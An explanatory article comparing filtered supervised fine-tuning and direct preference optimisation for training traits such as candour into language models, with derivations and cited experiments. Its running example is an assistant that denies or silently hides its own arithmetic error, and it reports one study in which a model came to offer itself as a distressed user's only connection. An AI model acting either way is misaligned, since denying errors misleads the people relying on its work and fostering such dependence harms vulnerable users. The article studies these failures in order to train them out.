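# Preference optimisation and supervised imitation for shaping the behaviour of language models

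## Traits, trajectories and two ways to train on them

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and preference optimisation are two methods for changing a language model's behaviour after its initial, general training. Both start from recorded outputs that a person or another model has judged. SFT trains the model to reproduce good outputs. Preference optimisation trains it on pairs of responses to the same input, one better and one worse, and makes the better response more probable relative to the worse one. Developers use both methods to make models more helpful and less harmful, and increasingly to give them a character, such as a candid or cautious one.

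### What a language model outputs

A language model assigns probabilities to text. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for any stretch of text it gives a probability to every token that might come next. A program picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The probability of a whole reply $y$ to a prompt $x$ is therefore a product:

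$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x) \cdot \pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \cdots \pi_\theta(y_T \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{T-1})$$

Here $y_1$ is the first token of the reply and $y_T$ is the last. Each factor is the probability of one token given the prompt and the tokens before it, and $\theta$ denotes the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The model's output distribution is the set of probabilities of all possible replies. Someone who asks a model the same question twice may get two different answers, both drawn from that distribution. Calling a model candid means that, where candour matters, candid replies have most of the probability.

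Pre-training, the first stage, fits this distribution to a huge collection of text. The resulting model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages, Lambert (2025) compares how two models continue the opening words of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. Llama 3.1 405B Base, which has only been pre-trained, names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar, the last in the style of an encyclopaedia. Tülu 3 405B, which also went through post-training, answers in two sentences and stops.

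Post-training covers everything after that first stage. According to *WildTrace* (2026), current recipes typically combine SFT, direct preference optimisation (DPO, the form of preference optimisation that matters most here) and reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to produce the kind that earned a high reward. Lambert thinks that a light post-training recipe mostly amplifies behaviour already latent in the base model, though he doubts that this still describes the compute-heavy recipes of the leading laboratories. Training for a single trait usually uses a light recipe, so if he is right, it mostly shifts probability between replies that the model could already have given.

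### Traits, trajectories and scores

A trait is a disposition that shows in a model's behaviour across many situations. A user can ask for one in a prompt, but the effect lasts only while the model follows the prompt. Training puts the trait into the model's parameters. Lambert calls this character training and reports that fine-tuning on personality-specific data is more robust than prompting. He also notes that there was still little public literature on it in mid-2026.

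One of his examples helps show what a trait is and isn't. Researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct towards several personalities and asked each version where to buy steroids. The original model refused in one flat line. The sarcastic version brought up Arnold Schwarzenegger, the caring one suggested healthier approaches, and the poetic one talked about rivers carving stone, but they all refused. They differed in surface style, which includes length, tone, formatting, stock phrases and other features that can change without changing what the model chooses. A change in style is enough to make a model sarcastic, because sarcasm is more or less a manner, but it isn't enough to make a model candid, because a model can sound frank and still hide a mistake.

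The training data consists of trajectories. A trajectory is the full record of one conversation or agent run, including every model turn, every action (such as running a command) and every reply from the environment. The term comes from reinforcement learning. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies it to individual tokens, so that each token is an action and the text so far is the state. In both uses, the model's early choices affect which situations it faces later. For example, an assistant that denies an error in its third message will probably face an annoyed user in its fourth.

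A score is a number for how strongly a trajectory, or one reply within it, shows the trait. People can assign scores, but at scale the scorer is usually a judge model, a language model that scores or compares outputs against a written rubric. In an interview that Lambert reproduces, Amanda Askell of Anthropic said that Claude's early character training used no human data. The model generated queries relevant to a trait, answered them, and then ranked its own answers against the description of the trait. Judge models make errors, however, and Türkoğlu (2026) points out in *Large Language Models* that even in the first DPO experiments, the wording of the judge's prompt affected the results.

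It also matters whose outputs the trajectories record. On-policy data are sampled from the model being trained, and off-policy data come from anywhere else, such as a person, a stronger model or an old log. According to Zhao and colleagues, off-policy data can expose a model to behaviour it would not reliably produce by itself, whereas training on on-policy data corrects it in the situations it gets into. Lambert notes that people working on preferences use "on-policy" loosely, to include outputs from the version of the model just before preference training, although the model has changed since.

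### Imitation and comparison

SFT adjusts the model's parameters to make each token of an example output more likely, given everything before it. Filtered SFT does this only with the trajectories that score highest for the trait. It leaves bad trajectories out of the training set without training the model against them, so they lose probability only to the extent that the good ones gain it.

Preference optimisation uses preference pairs, each consisting of two responses to the same input, one marked better (chosen) and one worse (rejected). OpenAI's guide to DPO gives the example of a user asking how cold San Francisco is today. The chosen reply describes morning clouds and gives a high and a low temperature. The rejected reply is a one-sentence statement that it isn't particularly cold. The chosen reply is both more informative and longer, and nothing in the pair shows which of these differences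 led to it being chosen.

The methods differ in how they update the model as well as in their data format. SFT makes per-token updates towards one particular text. Lambert describes preference training as acting on the whole response and as contrastive, meaning that its loss comes from comparing two responses. It therefore provides negative feedback, which SFT lacks. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) describes the aim of preference training as aligning the output distribution of a model already trained with SFT with what people prefer, and gives both honesty and style as examples of behaviour to encourage.

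Four pieces of machinery recur in both the research and the practice:

- The reference model is a frozen copy of the model, usually as it stood before preference training, against which DPO measures change.
- A KL penalty is a deduction that grows as the trained model's output distribution moves away from the reference model's (KL, or Kullback–Leibler, divergence is a standard measure of the difference between two distributions).
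- Beta is the setting that controls how strongly training holds the model to the reference. OpenAI's service accepts values from 0 to 2, and higher values preserve more of the old behaviour.
- LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, freezes the model's own weights and trains small added matrices in their place, which on GPT-3 cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of up to 10,000, according to *LoRA* (2021).

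### From cloning to comparison

Imitation is the older idea. Roboticists call it behavioural cloning, and it uses ordinary supervised learning on records of an expert's behaviour to predict what the expert would do in each situation. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) lists work from 1964 among the early studies. A famous later example is ALVINN, a small neural network for following roads. In *ALVINN*, Pomerleau (1988) trained the network on simulated road images to turn input from a camera and a laser range finder into a direction of travel. In *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau (1990) reported that the network could learn from a human driver's example in under five minutes, and that it then drove a modified van at up to 20 miles per hour.

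*An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* describes a known weakness of cloning, which is that errors cascade. A small mistake takes the vehicle somewhere the expert never went, and because the network has no example for that place, the next mistake is likely to be worse. A language model that imitates excellent conversations should have a similar problem. If the assistant in the records hardly ever erred, the records contain few examples of it admitting an error.

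People can often recognise good behaviour that they could not demonstrate, and learning from comparisons grew out of this difficulty. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second clips from Atari games and simulated robots, and asked which clip was better. Each judgment took three to five seconds on average. The researchers used these judgments to train a reward model, a network that predicts which behaviour people will prefer, and then used reinforcement learning to maximise the predicted reward. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip, a movement with no obvious formula.

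Researchers carried the method over to language models in 2019, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on its InstructGPT models, made it the standard. The recipe had three steps: SFT on demonstrations, a reward model fitted to human comparisons, and reinforcement learning against that reward model. The approach as a whole has the name reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Human labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. But the last step was heavy. Türkoğlu gives its cost for the largest models as 60 petaflop/s-days, a unit of total computation, against 4.9 for SFT. (Pre-training GPT-3 had taken 3,640.)

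*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, May 2023) introduced a method, DPO, that optimises the same objective by training directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. In the paper's summarisation test, with GPT-4 as judge, DPO won about 61% of comparisons and the reinforcement-learning method 57%, though the paper tested DPO only on models of up to six billion parameters. In *Lecture 6* of his course on post-training, Lambert recalls that people needed until about the autumn of 2023 to find the right data and settings, after which a run of open models used DPO. In *Lecture 1*, he estimates that DPO delivers 80% or more of the final performance at far lower cost, and says that reinforcement learning generally gives a better final result, though the evidence is mixed. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers has since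 drawn much of the attention. But a program can seldom check for a trait such as candour, so scored examples and preference pairs remain the natural material for training it.

### Consistency and nuance

To acquire a trait in any useful sense, a model must show it consistently when the wording, turn or pressure changes but nothing relevant does. Models can lose this consistency gradually over a long conversation, so a test of the first reply alone can miss the problem. Lambert describes an experiment by Lu and colleagues in which a simulated user in emotional distress talked at length with a model. By the sixteenth turn, the model had drifted far from its usual assistant manner. When the user asked whether it could be just the two of them forever, the model agreed and offered to be the user's only connection.

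Nuance means varying how the model expresses a trait when the situation gives a reason to. A well-trained model can be both consistent and nuanced, but training for one quality can damage the other.

An assistant that should admit its errors without apologising for everything has to be both consistent and nuanced. Consistency means admitting a wrong total whether the user points it out politely or rudely, in the second message or the twentieth. Nuance means treating a misplaced comma more lightly than a wrong drug dose, and standing by a correct total when a user complains about it. If training simply makes apologies more likely everywhere, the assistant will do very well on a test that contains only real errors, because it apologises every time, however the user phrases the complaint. But it will also apologise for correct answers. Training can also make the assistant inconsistent. If examples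 meant to show responses adjusted to the stakes also happen to vary with the user's temper, the model may learn to respond to the temper. In that case it looks flexible but admits its mistakes mainly to polite users.

### Three replies to one prompt

A small numerical example illustrates both methods. An assistant has added up a user's expenses and got the total wrong. The user replies that the figure doesn't match the receipts. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the model has only three possible replies, and a judge model has scored each for candour on a scale of 1 to 10.

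| Reply | What it does | Score | Probability before training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Admits the error and fixes it | 9 | 0.2 |
| B | Fixes it silently | 6 | 0.5 |
| C | Denies it | 2 | 0.3 |

The model's average score is 0.2 × 9 + 0.5 × 6 + 0.3 × 2 = 5.4. Filtered SFT with a cut-off of 8 would train only on reply A. Preference optimisation could use three pairs: A over B, A over C, and B over C. The last pair shows that a silent repair is still better than a denial, which is information the filter discards.

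Two models can both average 6.6 after training and still behave differently. In the first, all the probability of C has moved to B, so A, B and C have probabilities of 0.2, 0.8 and 0. This model never denies the error, but it admits it no more often than before. In the second, 0.4 has moved from B to A, which gives 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. This model usually admits the error but still denies it three times in ten.

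The probabilities of these three replies also don't show what the second model would do with a different prompt. It may have acquired a preference for owning up, in the functional sense of a tendency to choose that outcome which persists when style, format and setting change. (The term implies nothing about experience.) Or it may have learned only the style of an admission, an apologetic opening and a certain tone, which happened to appear in reply A. The judge would give a higher score on this prompt in either case. For any attempt to train a trait this way, we therefore need to find out which of the two methods shapes the trait better and what the model has learned when its score rises.

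## Scoring trajectories and imitating the best

Filtered SFT is the simpler of the two methods, and most of its work comes before training. A developer writes scenarios in which the trait could appear, samples trajectories, writes a rubric, has a judge model score the trajectories, checks the judge's scores against human judgments, discards the low-scoring trajectories and fine-tunes on the rest. The same scores can be used to build preference pairs, so the two methods share every step before filtering.

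### Scenarios and samples

A good scenario lets the model either show the trait or fail to show it. For candour, that means situations where being candid is difficult, such as when a user has just found a mistake in the assistant's work. The set also needs users who complain about correct answers, so that the model has examples of defending them.

Developers often have another model write the scenarios. In *SOTOPIA-π*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to train social skill by filtered SFT. They gave GPT-4 short prompts from existing collections of social situations and asked it to write scenarios in which two characters each have a private goal. For example, the prompt "Travel without food" became a road trip on which one friend wants to keep going and the other wants to find a meal. Each round of training used 100 scenarios with ten conversations each, and none of the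 training scenarios appeared in the test.

The trajectories can come from a stronger teacher or from the model itself. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of AI research agents, treats these as the two main ways to build SFT data automatically. If a model always denies its errors, its samples will contain no admissions to select, so the admissions have to come from a teacher. But the model's own samples use its usual wording, so training on them has less to change apart from the trait.

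It takes less work to train on existing text that carries a personality label. In *Do Personality-Tuned LLMs Make Better Social Agents?*, Krabbe and Shi (2026) fine-tuned two small models on labelled social media posts and dialogues. Three judge models rated the fine-tuned models no better at playing a given personality than the originals. Krabbe and Shi recommend paying more attention to the quality of the data and its fit to the task. This seems right, because a post by an extravert shows how extraverts write posts, which differs from what a model has to do in a conversation.

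### The rubric and the judge

A rubric describes the trait as behaviour that a judge model can identify in a transcript. A rubric for candour might give 9 or 10 to replies that state an error and correct it, 6 to replies that correct it without mentioning it, and 2 to replies that deny it. It would also need to give 9 or 10 to replies that politely stand by a correct answer.

Replies need a score for coherence as well as for the trait. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, had GPT-4o-mini score each reply from 1 to 100 on both. In one run on a trait of superstitious optimism, the model reached roughly the maximum trait score with replies that were mostly lucky emojis, and the problem was visible only in the coherence score.

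Agents can also be scored on either their outcomes or their steps. An outcome score is easy to compute and hard to dispute when a program can check the result, but it gives the same score to an agent that verified its work and one that got lucky. *ClawTrack* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark of 320 practical tasks in which a judge model also scores every turn. Using a task-specific rubric, the judge rates whether the turn serves the goal, whether it is efficient, how well it uses the available information and whether the agent checks its results. This process score correlated only moderately with success (r = 0.47). The researchers then scored about 20,000 trajectories from other sources and fine-tuned models of three sizes on the best. Compared with random selection, this raised the share of tasks that a model passed at least once in three tries by 10 to 19 percentage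 points. Some of that gain may be circular, because the same kind of grader selected the training data and scored the test, where a run passes only if its process score is also adequate.

A trait such as candour nearly always requires scoring the steps, because the final output may not show how the assistant behaved along the way. For example, an expense report can end with the right total even though the assistant twice denied that the first total was wrong.

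However trajectories are scored, people should also rate a sample of them without seeing the scores. Their ratings won't match the scores perfectly, since people disagree among themselves. In the SOTOPIA-π study, two annotators rated how far a character had achieved its goal in each conversation, and their pairwise agreement was about 80%. Agreement among judge models is easier to obtain. Wu and colleagues report an average correlation of 0.81 between four of them, which is reassuring about the rubric but wouldn't reveal a bias that all four share.

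### Choosing what to keep

Changes in a trait's strength come from selection. Roe and colleagues gave models one of seven traits, then repeatedly trained the original model on unfiltered samples from its latest successor. The trait mostly stayed level or faded, which makes sense because a perfect imitator of unselected samples only reproduces the distribution they came from. The exceptions were sensitive to small changes in the setup. One of the traits, superstitious optimism, grew in some runs with 24 examples in the first round, but with 26 it had almost vanished by the sixth round.

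There are two common selection rules. A threshold keeps every trajectory that scores above a cut-off. Best-of-N samples N trajectories for each scenario and keeps the highest-scoring one. A threshold guarantees a minimum quality, but easy scenarios supply most of the data and hard ones may supply none. Best-of-N keeps an example from every scenario, however poor that example is. Wang and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that thresholds needed careful tuning and worked badly across tasks of unequal difficulty, so for the model's own conversations they kept the top 20% within each scenario. *Learning Better Reasoning for Generative Recommendation with Semantic IDs* (2026), on product recommendation, combines the two rules by keeping the best of several sampled explanations only if it improves the prediction of what the customer will choose.

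The three replies to the user with the wrong expense total show how differently the rules act. Reply A admits the error (score 9, probability 0.2), B fixes it silently (6 and 0.5) and C denies it (2 and 0.3). Suppose that the model, once trained, reproduces the filtered data exactly. A threshold $c$ then gives each surviving reply its old probability divided by the total probability of the survivors:

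$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)}{\sum_{y':\, s(y') \ge c} \pi_{\text{old}}(y' \mid x)} \quad \text{if } s(y) \ge c, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

With a threshold of 5, A gets 0.2 / 0.7 = 0.29 and B gets 0.5 / 0.7 = 0.71. With a threshold of 8, only A is left. Best-of-4 returns A if at least one of the four samples is A, which has probability 1 − 0.8⁴ = 0.59. It returns C only if all four samples are denials, which has probability 0.3⁴, or less than 0.01. It returns B with the remaining probability of 0.40.

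| Rule | A (admits) | B (fixes silently) | C (denies) | Average score | KL divergence from the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 5.4 | 0 |
| Threshold of 5 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0 | 6.9 | 0.36 |
| Best-of-4 | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.01 | 7.7 | 0.52 |
| Threshold of 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 9.0 | 1.61 |

(The usual formula for the divergence of best-of-N, log N − (N − 1)/N, gives 0.64 here. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that this formula can be far from the exact value.)

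Samples that pass a threshold keep their original proportions relative to each other. Before training, the model was two and a half times as likely to repair an error silently as to admit it, and under the loose threshold it still is. It has stopped denying errors but hasn't learned that admitting one is better than quietly fixing it. The strict threshold does separate the best responses from the good ones, but it reduces variety. It discards four samples in five, and with real scenarios the remaining samples will come mostly from situations in which candour was easy. If the judge gives its highest scores to the most emphatic admissions, the strict threshold will also remove the low-key admissions that suit minor errors such as a misplaced comma.

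Best-of-N lies between the two, and repeating it helps. A second round of best-of-4 raises the probability of A to 0.97, exactly what one round of best-of-16 would have given, while a second round with the threshold of 5 changes nothing. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) states that, in general, one round of training on best-of-N samples makes a model only as good as best-of-N applied to the model it started from, so further improvement requires sampling again. *CUA-Master* (2026), on agents that operate a computer, follows a now typical recipe. Each round adds newly verified trajectories to the old ones and restarts SFT from the same base checkpoint to avoid drift. Once SFT stops producing gains, training switches to reinforcement learning.

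### The training loss

The loss for filtered SFT is the ordinary SFT loss on a smaller set. Write $D^+$ for the trajectories that survive the filter and $\tau_i$ for token $i$ of trajectory $\tau$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{\tau \in D^+} \sum_i m_i \log \pi_\theta(\tau_i \mid \tau_{<i})$$

The mask $m_i$ is 1 for tokens that the model wrote and 0 for all others. *Quality, Not Just Outcome* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study of coding agents, uses it in the standard way. The loss covers the assistant's messages and tool calls, including the commands it runs, while user messages and tool outputs serve only as context. Without the mask, training would also teach the model to imitate its users.

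A single score selects the whole trajectory, but the loss covers every turn the model took in it, including bad ones. Suppose an assistant denies an error in its third message and fully admits it in its fifth, and the judge rewards the ending. SFT then makes both the denial and the admission more likely. If individual turns are scored, a developer can set the loss mask to 0 for the denial but keep it as context, so the model learns to recover from a bad turn without learning to produce it.

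Cutting out the poor steps is riskier. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dependency-Aware Trajectory Refinement for Efficient Multi-Turn Agent Fine-Tuning*, compared two ways of doing it on 6,196 trajectories of agents answering questions about images. In the first, GPT-5.4 mapped which rounds supplied something that a later round used, and the researchers removed the dead ends. Average accuracy rose from 48.4% with unedited trajectories to 50.0%. In the second, they removed rounds that a judge model had marked as redundant, and accuracy fell to 44.3%, slightly below that of the model without fine-tuning. These deletions had removed the sources of facts that later rounds cited, so the student learned to cite sources it didn't have. Even careful pruning might make an agent less candid, since it can remove failed searches, which a candid agent should report.

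The loss also has no KL penalty. As *Agent Q* (2024), a paper on training autonomous agents, points out, only the limited number of training rounds keeps the model near its starting point. SFT also pushes hardest on the tokens the model gives the lowest probability. *On the Generalization of SFT* interprets this as a flawed reward implicit in the loss, and corrects it by scaling each token's update by the token's probability. The correction improved results in mathematics and coding, but *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports that it is unstable on other tasks. When the trajectories come from a teacher, the unlikely tokens will often be the teacher's turns of phrase, so the model can learn the teacher's style before anything else.

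### A reward of 0 or 1

Filtering and then imitating is a crude form of reinforcement learning. Eysenbach, Kumar and Gupta (2020), in *Reinforcement learning is supervised learning on optimized data*, proposed the general view some years ago, and Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, worked it out for language models. Reinforcement learning maximises the average reward $R$ of the trajectories that the model itself produces:

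$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}[R(\tau)]$$

The trajectories on file, however, come from whichever model produced them, here $\pi_0$. Weighting each of them by how much more or less likely it is under the current model corrects for that:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_0}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(\tau)}{\pi_0(\tau)} R(\tau)\right]$$

For any positive number $x$, it is true that $x \ge 1 + \log x$. Putting the ratio in place of $x$ gives

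$$J(\theta) \ge \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_0}[R(\tau) \log \pi_\theta(\tau)] + \text{constant}$$

Now let the reward be 1 for every trajectory that passes the filter and 0 for the rest. The discarded trajectories drop out of the right-hand side, leaving the negative of the SFT loss on those that passed. Reducing that loss therefore raises a lower bound on the average reward. If the model trains on its own samples, the bound is exact at the start, because the ratio is 1 everywhere, and loosens as the model moves away from its starting point.

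Qin and Springenberg illustrate the effect of the looseness with a choice between two levers. The right lever always gives a reward of 1, and the left one does so half the time. A log of random pulls contains equal numbers of each. The filter keeps all the right pulls and half the left ones, so a model that imitates the remaining pulls still chooses the left lever a third of the time. Its average reward rises from 3/4 to 5/6, when it could have been 1. The filter discards the failures, which would have shown that the left lever is worse. A noisy judge creates the same problem for a trait. If evasive replies pass the filter half the time and candid ones always do, and the model began with equal numbers of each, a third of its replies will still be evasive. Further rounds reduce the share slowly, to a fifth and then a ninth.

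Their first remedy samples better trajectories more often, using the whole range of scores instead of just pass or fail. In the expenses example, counting a reply once for clearing 5 and again for clearing 8 gives A a probability of 0.44 and B 0.56, and still rules out C. On a simulated kitchen task for a robot, this kind of sampling raised SFT's score from 45.6 to 58.2. The second remedy gives more weight during training to surviving trajectories that the current model has become more likely to produce. In the lever example, the model ends up choosing the right lever every time. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, a model trained with such weights solved 20, against 17 for ordinary SFT on the same thousand worked solutions. A difference of three problems is weak evidence, and Qin and Springenberg themselves warn that the method concentrates the model on a single action,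 which in their example happened to be the right one.

Neither remedy puts the failures back into the data, which avoids one risk. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) explains that training directly against bad trajectories can wreck a model because the loss can keep falling without limit, whereas a loss built only from good examples has a lower bound. But without negative examples, the model stays close to whatever produced the samples and stops improving until someone draws new ones.

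### Cloning and self-reinforcement in SOTOPIA-π

Wang and colleagues ran the whole procedure on conversations and had people check the result. They trained three versions of Mistral-7B, a small open model. The first, trained by cloning, imitated conversations between two GPT-4 agents. The second, trained by self-reinforcement, imitated the best conversations between two copies of Mistral-7B. The third went through cloning and then self-reinforcement. GPT-4 supplied the scores for the filter by rating from 0 to 10 how far each character had achieved its goal.

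For the test, each model talked to GPT-3.5 in 14 hard scenarios, two conversations per scenario. GPT-4 and human annotators rated the same 28 conversations:

| Model | GPT-4's rating | People's rating | Correlation between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, untrained | 3.25 | 2.89 | 0.76 |
| Self-reinforcement | 3.96 | 3.32 | 0.86 |
| Cloning | 4.82 | 3.55 | 0.73 |
| Cloning, then self-reinforcement | 5.71 | 4.29 | 0.58 |
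| GPT-4 as the agent | 5.89 | 5.25 | 0.86 |

The best student had almost caught up with its teacher by GPT-4's ratings, but had covered only a little over half the distance by people's. GPT-4 rated it 2.46 points higher than the untrained model, while people rated it 1.40 points higher, so the gap between the two kinds of rating grew from 0.36 to 1.42. Some conversations score well because the character achieved its goal, and others because they contain something that GPT-4 overrates. Training on the top scorers makes both more common, so one should expect filtering to widen the gap. With 28 conversations, the human figures are uncertain (the gain in goal completion just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, at p = 0.06), but the correlation in the final row for the student supports the same conclusion. People therefore need to rate the trained model's outputs even if the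 judge was checked before training, and the final test should preferably use a judge that wasn't used for filtering.

The filter selected conversations only for goal completion, yet people also found the best student more believable, better at maintaining relationships and less likely to break social rules. A model trained by imitation copies everything in the selected conversations, and these seem to have been better in several ways. It can also pick up undesirable habits from the conversations it imitates.

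### Top-scored, random and bottom trajectories

Wang and colleagues didn't train a model on randomly chosen conversations, so their study can't separate the effect of selection from that of training on more conversations. The study by Li and colleagues can separate the two, but it looked at coding agents rather than a personality trait. They started from 155,144 trajectories in which a large teacher model had fixed a software bug and the fix had passed its tests, so all of them would get the same outcome score.

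To rank the runs, the researchers used a formula with seven measures, all computed from the log without a judge model. Among other things, it rewards an agent for narrowing the set of files it works on, for doing what it just said it would do, and for trying something different after an error. Five students then compared pairs of successful runs on the same task. They did not see the scores, and each pair was shown in both orders. The verdict changed with the order in 176 of 900 pairs. In the rest, the students agreed with the formula 79% of the time.

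Li and colleagues next built matched sets of 1,024 trajectories, with similar mixtures of sources and a similar spread of tasks, and fine-tuned the same 30-billion-parameter model on each using LoRA. The test was SWE-Bench Verified, a collection of 500 real software issues:

| Training set | Issues solved |
|---|---|
| None | 24.4% |
| Random | 24.8% |
| Lowest scores | 21.8% |
| Shortest | 24.2% |
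| Highest scores | 27.6% |
| Highest scores, matched in length to the random set | 27.0% |
| Highest ratings from GPT-4o | 28.4% |

Imitating a random set of successful runs hardly helped, and imitating the messiest ones made the model worse than no training. High-scoring runs take fewer steps, but the formula did more than pick short runs. When the researchers gave the top-scoring set the same distribution of lengths as the random set, most of the gain remained, and choosing the shortest runs gave no gain.

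However, the model trained on the top set solved only 14 more of the 500 issues than the one trained on the random set. Each score has a sampling error of about two percentage points, and the researchers trained only one model per set. The difference of 29 issues between the top and bottom sets is more convincing. When the researchers removed the measure of whether actions match announcements, the model trained on the new top set solved only 23.0% of the issues, fewer than the untrained model. Either that measure accounts for most of the scoring's benefit, or results vary considerably between single training runs.

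GPT-4o, given a written rubric, chose the best set of trajectories, but scoring the 38,382 that were short enough to use cost an estimated $2,750, whereas the formula costs cents. No such formula exists for candour, because a log of file edits doesn't record whether an admission was honest, so scoring a trait will usually require a model judge. Formulas can also destroy variety. The researchers dropped one candidate measure, which favoured exploring first and editing later, because 99.9% of its top-ranked runs followed that pattern.

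The fine-tuned models picked up only some of the behaviour in their training data. The model trained on the top set averaged 51 steps per issue, against 58 for the random set and 63 for the bottom set. But recovery from errors hardly carried over. On a 0-to-1 scale of how much an agent changes its approach after an error, the top trajectories averaged 0.83, and the model trained on them scored 0.19.

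## Training on pairs of better and worse responses

Filtered SFT discards bad responses, but preference optimisation uses them as the rejected responses in preference pairs. DPO trains on these pairs with a loss that Rafailov and colleagues derived from the reinforcement learning objective. The assumptions in that derivation help explain why training can make the better response less likely, which is DPO's best-known fault.

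### From a reward to a loss

Suppose that every reply $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a known reward $r(x, y)$. Reinforcement learning from human feedback looks for the model $\pi$ that maximises the average reward minus a KL penalty:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Without the penalty, the best model would give the highest-scoring reply every time. The penalty grows as the model moves away from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and beta sets how strong the penalty is.

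The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi / \pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the model's own replies. Dividing the whole objective by $-\beta$ therefore turns the problem into minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log\left(e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\right)\right]$$

The terms inside the second logarithm don't sum to 1 over all replies. Call their sum $Z(x)$. Dividing each term by $Z(x)$ gives a proper probability distribution, $\pi^*$, and changes the objective only by a constant. What remains is the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$, which is zero when the two are equal and positive otherwise. The optimum is therefore

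$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

In the expenses example, reply A admits the error, B fixes it silently and C denies it. Their reference probabilities are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. Dividing their scores by 10 gives rewards of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2. With a beta of 0.1, the formula multiplies the reference probabilities by $e^9$, $e^6$ and $e^2$, which gives about 1,621, 202 and 2. Dividing these by their sum gives A a probability of 0.89, B 0.11 and C 0.001, and the average score is 8.7. The optimal model is eight times as likely to admit the error as to repair it silently, whereas silent repairs were still more likely than admissions after the loose filter. With a beta of 1, the probabilities would be 0.28, 0.51 and 0.21, which are close to the reference probabilities.

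Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a real model, because the sum runs over every possible reply. Rafailov and colleagues got round this by solving the formula for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Apart from a constant that depends only on the prompt, a reply's reward is beta times the logarithm of the factor by which the optimal model multiplies its probability. This term is 0.149 for A and −0.551 for C. The difference of 0.7 equals the difference between their rewards.

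The link to preference pairs is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the outcomes of comparisons. It makes the probability that one reply beats another depend only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

With a difference of 0.7, A beats C in 67% of comparisons. Because both rewards contain the same $\beta \log Z(x)$, it cancels. Now put the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of $\pi^*$, and write $\hat r(y)$ for $\beta \log(\pi_\theta(y \mid x) / \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x))$, the reward implied by the model's current probabilities. Taking the negative logarithm of the probability of the recorded choices gives the DPO loss, in which $y^+$ is the chosen response and $y^-$ the rejected one:

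$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(\hat r(y^+) - \hat r(y^-)\big)\right]$$

Each pair requires only four numbers, the log-probabilities of both responses under the model being trained and under the reference model. Lambert notes that computing the reference model's log-probabilities in advance cuts peak memory by about half.

The Bradley–Terry assumption fits scored data badly. A judge model that gives A a 9 and C a 2 will mark A as better every time, not 67% of the time. With such labels, the loss keeps falling as C's probability shrinks towards zero, so the loss doesn't stop training at the ideal optimum. Variants that address this include conservative DPO, which assumes that a fraction of the labels are wrong, and identity preference optimisation (IPO), which aims for a fixed margin between the two responses.

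### The gradient

The gradient of the loss shows what each update does:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r(y^-) - \hat r(y^+)\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The last bracket raises the chosen response's log-probability and lowers the rejected response's. The factor in front of it is a weight between 0 and 1, which starts at 0.5 for every pair because the model and the reference are identical. The weight falls towards 0 for pairs the model learns to order correctly and rises towards 1 for pairs it orders wrongly, so training concentrates on the model's remaining mistakes. When Rafailov and colleagues removed the weight, the model could degenerate.

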